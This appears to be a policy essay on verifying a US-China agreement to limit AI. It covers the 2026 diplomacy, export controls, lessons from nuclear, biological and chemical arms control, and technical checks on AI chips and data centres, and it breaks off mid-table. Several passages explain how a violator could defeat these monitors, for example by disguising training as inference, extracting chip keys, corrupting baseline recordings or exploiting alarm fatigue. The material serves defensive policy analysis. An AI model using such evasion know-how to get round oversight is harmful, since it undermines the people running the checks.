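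Trump did not want to go further. Before the talks, he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he did not want the two countries to open up their work to each other, because the United States was at least a year ahead. Epoch puts the average gap at seven months. Whichever figure is right, a president who believes he has a long lead will see little reason to give it up for a shared limit or to admit Chinese inspectors.

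The channel was not yet working when the leaders met again. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the two governments still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent said the November talks would cover how to send warnings and share methods for testing advanced models.

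Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. According to China's state news agency, quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

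Bessent gave a more specific American account the next day, saying that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The narrower version would allow AI to conduct smaller operations alone. Either version would be very hard to check, since an outsider who sees a military strike cannot tell whether a person or a program ordered it.

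Neither account mentions a limit on training, chips or the speed of development. Trump did say both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That seems to conflict with his remarks in September, although he may have meant rules each country would set for itself.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December (TASR, *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed in September to meet there. A broader agreement looks unlikely because the United States had already narrowed the summit's agenda by July (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026).

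### How export controls help and hurt

The United States has been tightening its control over the chip supply while holding talks with China. It leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that began working together on technology supply chains in December 2025. On 15 November 2026, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners in the group had signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The partners are the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

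This declaration is the closest agreement to the chip club described above, but its signatories do not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. It protects the members' supply chains and does not limit the AI they build. VOA reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about the declaration, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

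A day after the announcement, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on chips in third countries. It increases scrutiny of exports to several countries and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent out computing power. With a licence, Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called the company's second-tier AI chip. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week.

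Export controls can help a chip-based agreement by keeping chips out of countries that might refuse inspections, and by keeping production in a few places where inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory. In Scher and colleagues' draft, they are also the main tool for dealing with states that do not join. The United States could also offer to relax them in exchange for China accepting limits and inspections.

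But the same controls give Beijing reasons to doubt an American proposal. If the United States restricts China's access to chips while promising to stay ahead, Chinese officials may see a compute limit as another way to preserve the American lead. Controls also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which would be harder for foreigners to monitor. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to develop their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. China might have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, so it is hard to say how much of this effort the controls caused.

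The rule on remote access is the clearest example of the conflict. It denies Chinese companies computing power now, as intended, but may make a later agreement harder to verify. Barnett recommends renting out computing power because the chips stay in large data centres that governments can find. A future inspector could count the chips that a Chinese company rents in a third country, but a company that loses access may turn to domestic or smuggled chips, which are harder to trace.

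Scher and colleagues' draft could reduce the conflict because it denies chips to countries outside the agreement rather than to China specifically. If China joined, it could keep and use AI chips at monitored sites, on the condition that it accepted inspections. The United States would have to negotiate over export controls, which it declined to do in September, and China would have to admit inspectors to its data centres.

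## What verification has to show, and the record of arms control

Any government that agrees to limit AI will need to check what the other side has declared. Nuclear inspectors check that a declaration is correct (everything in it is true) and complete (it leaves nothing out). The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has to check both, and in a report to its board it called this its right and its obligation (IAEA, 2013).

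Correctness is easier to check than completeness because inspectors know where to go and what they should find there. To check completeness, they have to search a whole country for something that may not exist. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but will struggle to prove that no team anywhere is working on one. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that nothing is hidden. If inspectors think there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden site, and their search would find such a site half the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 11 percent.

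AI verification divides in the same way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would have to confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Checks on declared material sometimes expose an omission. North Korea's first nuclear declaration did not match what inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found, so in early 1993 the agency asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused, and that April the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council. The IAEA contrasts this with South Africa, which cooperated, though showing that its declaration was complete still took a "difficult, lengthy and eventually successful process".

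The limited supply of AI chips also helps verification. Harack and colleagues note that if inspectors know how many AI chips exist and can account for most of them, only the rest are available for hidden work. But less than 1 percent of the world's stock would be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and secret chip production would make the inspectors' count too low.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

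Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may be too dangerous for a state to allow, because inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable or how few weapons it holds. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limits on weapons.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and the watcher detects it with probability τ. S is what the two states together save by having a deal, which is also the most the watcher can offer as a reward for keeping it. G is how much better off the cheat is with new weapons than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a deal can deter cheating if

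(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance that the cheating becomes known. It can become known through detection or success, because the model assumes that a state with a new weapon will reveal it to gain bargaining power. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Suppose that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10 percent. The watcher then needs at least a 33 percent chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If λ is 20 percent, it needs at least 88 percent.

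If spies and satellites can provide enough certainty to deter cheating, no inspections are necessary. Otherwise the inspected state has to open up, and if the other side learns too much, it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. A deal survives only if monitoring can deter cheating without revealing that much. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

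Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and were hard to hide. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so France wanted inspectors. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Negotiators can save a deal by agreeing to narrower inspections. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The United States and the Soviet Union settled on more limited access in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States had devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing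 the design of permitted ones.

Data centres could raise similar problems. Counting chips would be easiest if inspectors knew where they all were, but Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that rely on AI to keep those locations secret. Baker and colleagues worry about the theft of models, data and code. An inspection that exposed a model's weights could give a rival the technology the agreement was meant to restrain.

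Both groups therefore favour checks that, like the missile sensor, confirm compliance and reveal little else. Harack and colleagues think such checks could cover data centres after a few years of serious work, but are much less hopeful about checking detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them.

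### Detecting a violation in time

Inspectors also have to notice cheating before it pays off. The nuclear agency works with an amount of material and a deadline. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The deadline depends on the conversion time, which is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. These are some of the values in the IAEA's safeguards glossary:

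| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times assume that the state already has the necessary plants and has practised with dummy parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors should normally detect a loss within about the conversion time. If the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity, inspectors can take longer, which makes routine inspection less demanding.

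An AI agreement could define a significant quantity of training compute. Scher and colleagues' draft sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 percent of full speed, 100 H100s would take about 290 days to reach that limit, 1,000 would take 29 days, and 10,000 would take three days. Inspectors who visited a large data centre once a month could miss an entire run unless they had reliable records of what the chips had been doing.

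Nuclear accounting works because diverted plutonium is missing from the store, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and a chip that has done a banned job looks the same as before. A compute limit would also have to fall as training methods improved, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb in ten years.

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspection system. Harack and colleagues attribute this partly to the great powers' belief that secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Defensive and offensive work are also so similar that inspectors would have had to examine the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets.

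The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Around 1974 it founded Biopreparat, which claimed to be a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines but secretly developed weapons based on diseases such as plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. The armed forces also ran their own laboratories, and in April 1979 anthrax escaped from one of them in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it.

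Biopreparat stayed hidden for about 15 years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Alibek said he had believed the Americans were running a similar programme. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but without inspections it could not prove that it had stopped.

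Inspections alone might not have exposed the programme. British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, after Pasechnik had told them what to look for. Much of what they saw alarmed them, but their hosts denied making weapons.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq, unlike the Soviet Union, was under regular inspection. During the 1980s, the nuclear agency's inspectors visited declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, thousands of people worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites. Allison and Herzog (2025) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the inspection system largely missed this programme. Coe and Vaynman judge that Iraq had come very close to a nuclear weapon.

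The programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991 and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. That June, inspectors acting on intelligence photographed trucks carrying uranium-enrichment equipment away from a site they were trying to enter. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July.

The agency had always had the legal authority to look for undeclared material, but in practice it had checked declared facilities one by one. The US Department of Energy (2021) records that the agency's board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspections should check whether states' declarations are complete as well as correct. In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol. States that accept it report on more of their nuclear industry and give inspectors access to more places.

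The protocol applies only to states that agree to it, and even in those states it is hard to establish whether everything has been declared. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with a protocol in force. For 61 others, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material. This left open whether those states had undeclared nuclear work, though the agency was not accusing them of it.

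Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but could not convince the United States that it had done so. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons and also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and Washington was trying to have him overthrown. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed the inspectors because he feared their access would help Washington overthrow him, and that American officials mistook this fear for guilt.

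They also claim that, without this trade-off, full inspections would have prevented the 2003 invasion. That is harder to accept, because removing Saddam had become an American aim in its own right. Iraq also planned to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, so a single inspection that found nothing would not have been enough.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives members a much stronger power to search undeclared sites. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues' draft for AI would instead require its council to approve each inspection.

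The host still has some protection. It can cover unrelated equipment, negotiate over access to sensitive rooms, and keep the inspectors out of the site for up to four and a half days after they enter the country.

Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection. There have been occasions to use it. In September 2017, international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of its declared chemical weapons, almost 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was found in Salisbury, England, poisoned with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. If Britain was right, Russia had probably left something out of its declaration, yet Britain did not demand a challenge inspection.

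Such restraint has several plausible explanations. A violator could move a small stock of nerve agent within four days, and an inspection that found nothing would make the accused look innocent. The accused could also retaliate with a demand of its own. An accuser may have to reveal how it knew where to look, and Coe and Vaynman cite research finding that disclosing such evidence can make later cheating harder to detect. The existence of the right may have deterred some violations, but no one can know how many.

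An AI agreement could make inspections of undeclared sites less politically difficult by choosing some of the sites at random, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation. Moving 10,000 chips in four days would be much harder than moving a few flasks, but deleting a model or its training records would be easier than either.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium because it usually requires large, visible plants. Allison and Herzog explain that assembling a weapon is much harder to observe because it can take place in small laboratories. A large training run resembles the production stage because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

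Research into better training methods, like assembling a weapon, can be hard to detect because it can be done on a small scale. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

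A secret AI project might also employ fewer people who could expose it. The number of people able to advance frontier AI is probably similar to Biopreparat's workforce, but if AI systems take over most of the research, as Scher thinks they may, a project could manage with a small, loyal staff. Inspectors would then lose much of the help that defectors gave in the Soviet case.

Governments may also demand more certainty than they did in the past. Harack and colleagues point out that states that gave up biological and chemical weapons could still rely on nuclear ones, whereas advanced AI may have no substitute. The more a violator stands to gain, the more reliable detection has to be. Coe and Vaynman use this logic to explain why a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, where a few hidden weapons would matter far more. By the same reasoning, an agreement that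 left both sides with strong AI models should be easier to verify than a complete ban.

Arms control offers the least guidance on whether safety measures work. An inspector who watches workers cut up a missile knows that it will never fly, but an inspector who confirms that an AI model passed a safety test does not know whether the model is safe. Baker and colleagues stress that verifying compliance with a technical rule, such as a compute limit or a maximum score on a risk test, does not show that the rule addresses the danger. A developer could therefore make a correct and complete declaration about an unsafe model.

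## Checking declared chips and data centres

A state that joined an agreement on AI would declare its AI chips, where they are and what they are used for. Inspectors would then check that the chips are at the declared sites and were used only for the declared work. Governments could start counting chips with tools they already have. Checking how the chips were used is much harder, because chips that run models for customers can also be used to train a banned model.

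### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. A developer can spread one training run over many small sites that are easy to overlook, but almost all advanced chips come from a few factories. Inspectors at those factories could record every chip's serial number and follow it to a declared site. The number of chips produced, minus the number inspectors have seen destroyed, should then equal the number they can find. If inspectors did not witness the destruction, an operator could claim that a diverted chip had broken.

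Chips already in use are harder to account for, because they left the factory before any such system existed. Inspectors would have to compare states' declarations with manufacturers' sales figures, and then visit the sites.

Inspectors need to check only a random sample of the declared chips at each site. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips. If 1 percent of them (1,000 chips) are missing, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1 percent (100 chips) are missing, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The extra checks would be worth doing, because even 100 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement within a year.

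A count shows where the chips were on one day. To make sure they stay there, Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras and repeat visits, which governments could introduce almost immediately if the host state agreed.

### Locating chips from a distance

Timed signals could replace some of those visits. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km. Real networks are slower, which makes the estimate less precise but can't make a distant chip seem close. Timings from several servers can narrow down the area, though not to a single building.

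The key is the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could send replies from the expected place while the chip worked elsewhere. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language update of Scher and Thiergart's report, warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

The United States may soon require location checks on advanced AI chips, though to stop smuggling rather than to verify a treaty. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make chipmakers track these chips through inspections, company declarations or timed signals. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative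 Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that it could meet them. Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing.

Timed signals may also be the cheapest of the three options. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, concluded this in September, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put the bill into the annual defence package, but Congress still had to pass it.

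Some tracking has already begun. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialised cloud providers outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is probably about 1 percent of the world's stock. The software estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

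This should provide useful experience at a scale no laboratory test could match. However, the customers who run the software mostly want to keep buying chips, whereas a government breaking a treaty would try much harder to defeat the software. A treaty would also need a system that the US and Chinese governments both trusted and that covered Chinese-made chips.

### How much computing a small gap can hide

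Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can calculate the most computing it could have done. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that run at 40 percent of full speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The operator then accounts for this capacity job by job, and inspectors look at whatever remains unexplained. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting. If 5 percent is unexplained, that is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three quarters of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4 and 16 times the limit in the draft agreement. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator would have to account for 99.7 percent of the site's capacity.

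Even an honest operator would struggle to do that, because nobody knows exactly how efficiently a given job should run. If the chips could run at 42 percent of full speed instead of 40, the site's capacity would be 5 percent larger than the inspectors believed, and the same 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would go undetected. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of efficiency as an unsolved research problem.

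Compute accounting therefore suits an agreement that bans only the largest training runs. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a violator would have to hide about a third of this site's capacity for the whole 90 days.

### Re-running a sample of the work

An operator could also declare jobs it never ran. Inspectors can guard against this by repeating some of the declared work. While training a model, the operator regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and gives the inspectors a hash of each one. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and any change to the data changes it completely. The hash does not reveal the weights, but it prevents the operator from substituting a different snapshot later.

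After the training run, the inspectors pick a segment of it at random. The operator supplies the snapshot from the start of that segment, along with the code and the training data, and a data centre that both sides trust reruns the segment. The result should match the next snapshot.

Suppose that inspectors re-run 1 percent of all segments and that 300 segments are false. Each false segment has a 99 percent chance of escaping selection, so the chance of missing all of them is

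0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent.

This result depends on the size of the segments and hardly at all on their total number. In the capacity example, 1,000 chips perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in an hour. If inspectors treat that as one segment, a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would make about 700 segments false, and inspectors would have a 0.1 percent chance of missing them all. If each segment instead covered an hour's work by all 100,000 chips, the hidden run could fit into seven segments, and inspectors would miss it 93 percent of the time. Either way, the trusted data centre would need about 1,000 chips to keep up.

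These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If it exposed one only half the time, the chance of missing all 300 would rise from 5 to 22 percent. Re-running also cannot uncover a job that the operator left out of its records. If the records show the chips were idle, there is nothing to re-run, so inspectors need independent evidence of when the chips were working.

### Why identical jobs can give different results

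Two runs of the same job may not match exactly, even if nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

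AI chips add many numbers in parallel. The order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the software version, how many chips share the job and how many requests they process together. A different order can change the rounding slightly, which can lead a language model to choose a different word, and the rest of its answer may then differ too.

One way to handle this is to record those conditions and repeat the additions in the original order. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that describes a complete checking system, takes this approach. It reports that software imitating the original order reproduced a small model's output exactly, so the re-run does not need the same type of chip. During inference, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, which keeps the record short. Operators would have to avoid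 a few operations whose order is random.

Inspectors could instead accept any result that is statistically close to the original. This is easier for operators, but every difference that inspectors tolerate could hide a little data.

A reader of the draft objected that exact repetition requires every piece of software involved, including code from outside suppliers, to behave predictably, and that any update could break it. The author replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step builds on the ones before it. The author suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready. The lack of such methods is a serious limitation, because most proposed agreements would restrict training.

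### Watching and limiting network traffic

Network taps could reveal work that is missing from the records. A tap copies the data passing between a group of chips and the outside world. In the working draft, the tap sends inspectors only hashes of this traffic, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data and show which job it came from. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that would do this on a data centre's link to the outside.

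For inference, the monitored group could be as small as a few hundred chips. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data with each other. Inspectors would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap its internal links as well. Both proposals are still designs, and the draft calls for engineers to test the arrangement and try to break it before anyone relies on it.

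Inspectors could also limit the traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking 128 chips closely to each other but giving the group only a slow connection to everything else. As a rough illustration, if the group produced 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each, a connection that carries one megabyte a second would be more than enough. But to train a model with a trillion weights together with other groups, the group might have to share about two terabytes of updates at every step, which would take 23 days over the same connection.

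Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing the operator's code. However, developers are finding ways to train models with less communication. The communication limit also cannot stop a single group of chips from training a model on its own. At 40 percent of full speed, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so a training cap that low would require smaller groups or additional checks.

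The distinction between training and inference is becoming less useful. Developers improve many models by having them attempt tasks and reinforcing the successful attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, even though its purpose is training. An agreement that exempted all inference would miss a growing part of how developers make models more capable.

### Reading a chip's power draw

The current a chip draws depends on what it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program that learned from these recordings could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not learned from. Training is recognisable mainly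 because the chip regularly stops to update the model's weights, which changes its power draw.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. They tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the weight updates raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a violator would need more chips or time.

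Chips already contain built-in sensors, and a related study by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari used readings from these sensors with similar success. But the operator's software reports those readings and could falsify them. An external sensor avoids this problem, although inspectors would have to install it and protect it from tampering.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of cheating to learn from. A program learned what the current looks like during declared work on an H200 and raised an alarm when the pattern changed. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in all. The recordings from the test day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, each lasting five seconds to four minutes. The program detected every one, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm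 in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate would be far too high for a large site. If each of 100,000 chips caused one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 270,000 a day. The true rate is also very uncertain, because the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of those 8.8 hours. Inspectors who see too many false alarms may start ignoring alarms, as critics of the working draft pointed out, and a violator could exploit that. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an innocent mistake. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an inquiry and not directly to an accusation.

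The method also depends on honest recordings of the declared work. If the recordings omit a permitted job, inspectors will notice constant alarms whenever that job runs. If someone trains a model during the recording, the program may learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any warning. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the system with work they know is prohibited. In an exploratory test, a program that had learned from a few minutes of inference on one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of inference on other days.

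Both experiments used only one chip, and Kimpson's model was thousands of times smaller than the largest open-weight models. Neither involved a working data centre or an opponent who adjusted the disguise after each failure. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that work would be difficult to classify by power draw if a state was trying to hide it. The new results are better than their prediction suggested, but do not yet prove them wrong.

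### Monitors inside the chip or beside it

Chips could also keep records of their own work. Baker and colleagues think that built-in security features might eventually give inspectors the most precise evidence. These features can restrict a chip to approved software and protect data from the machine's owner. However, a government would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip, and might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), built-in meters that count operations and methods of proving how a model was trained are among the tools that treaties need most, but both are still at the research stage.

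Engineers could instead add a monitor to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, saves copies of its memory and controls which other chips it can connect to. Inspectors could use the copies to check whether the chip was doing what the operator declared. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed this kind of device as needing research, though that may reflect a lack of funding more than a bad estimate.

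If no available method can show what a chip is doing, inspectors can have it switched off. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires this, and has inspectors or approved devices check that the chips stay off. Governments could begin immediately, but the operator would lose the use of expensive equipment, which gives a state a strong reason to help develop better verification methods.

### Protecting secrets during the checks

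Most of these checks could expose valuable information. Inspectors who re-run training need the model's weights and data, and network traffic contains customers' questions. Even current sensors carry a risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which similar physical signals revealed parts of a model or the text that users had typed. A sensor that detects training might therefore also help inspectors steal the resulting model.

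Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that two governments have both verified, where computers would check compliance with the rules without showing either government the underlying information. Each government would worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. Their working draft cites a review of nuclear arms control which found that, after three decades of research, there was still no accepted way to prove that an electronic system had no hidden weakness.

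The draft proposes avoiding equipment that everyone has to trust. A sealed room would sit inside the operator's site, with no ordinary connection to the outside. The operator, the inspectors and a third party each bring computers that they trust. All three sets receive the same data and run the same check, and the room releases a brief result only if they agree. Simple glass devices split the optical signal that leaves the room, so both sides can see exactly what goes out. They can examine the glass under a microscope, which they could not do reliably with a modern processor.

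Small leaks would still be possible. A computer could be programmed to fail in a pattern that encodes information, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. The room would also need extremely good physical security, because even a slow leak could reveal something important.

Cryptography may eventually make the room unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular calculation produced a particular result without revealing the private data that went into it. These proofs are slow to produce. The draft cites an experiment in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, when the pass itself normally takes a small fraction of that time.

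Random sampling makes the amount of computing more manageable. In the draft's example, a company runs 200,000 chips and handles 17 billion requests a day. A hundred extra chips could be used to prove that the records for about 11,000 of those requests are correct. If none failed, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of all the requests had false records.

That calculation is encouraging, but it applies to a model much smaller than those at the frontier. The draft projects that each proof would cost ten times as much for a model 100 times larger. The calculation also covers only inference, and nobody has yet shown how to reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips efficiently inside such a proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven open problems that researchers would need to solve to make these proofs practical. For now, governments would probably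 have to rely on guarded rooms and trusted computers.

### How the main proposals compare

The most varied list of tools comes from Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. It contains ten methods in three groups:

- A state can use five of them without permission: satellite and other remote images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. These are most useful against undeclared projects.
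- Three require access: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- Two depend on the chips themselves: location tracking and automatic reports of prohibited use.

Wasil and colleagues expect that inspections of data centres could detect prohibited training only if the chips also kept logs of their activity. Without logs, inspectors would know a site's size but not what had been run on its chips.

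Baker and colleagues instead propose six redundant layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance without the others. If three independent layers each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, at least one would do so 87.5 percent of the time. But the layers may not be fully independent, since a government that controls a site and its staff could interfere with the taps, sensors and interviews together.

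Harack and colleagues make the most pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss, that training may quickly become more efficient, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. A system that worked under these conditions should also work under easier ones, but it would need more equipment at more sites.

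| Proposal | Main assumptions | Available now | Still to build | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A state tries to hide data centres or training runs | Intelligence methods, and inspections if the state agrees | Chips that report their location and use | No estimate |
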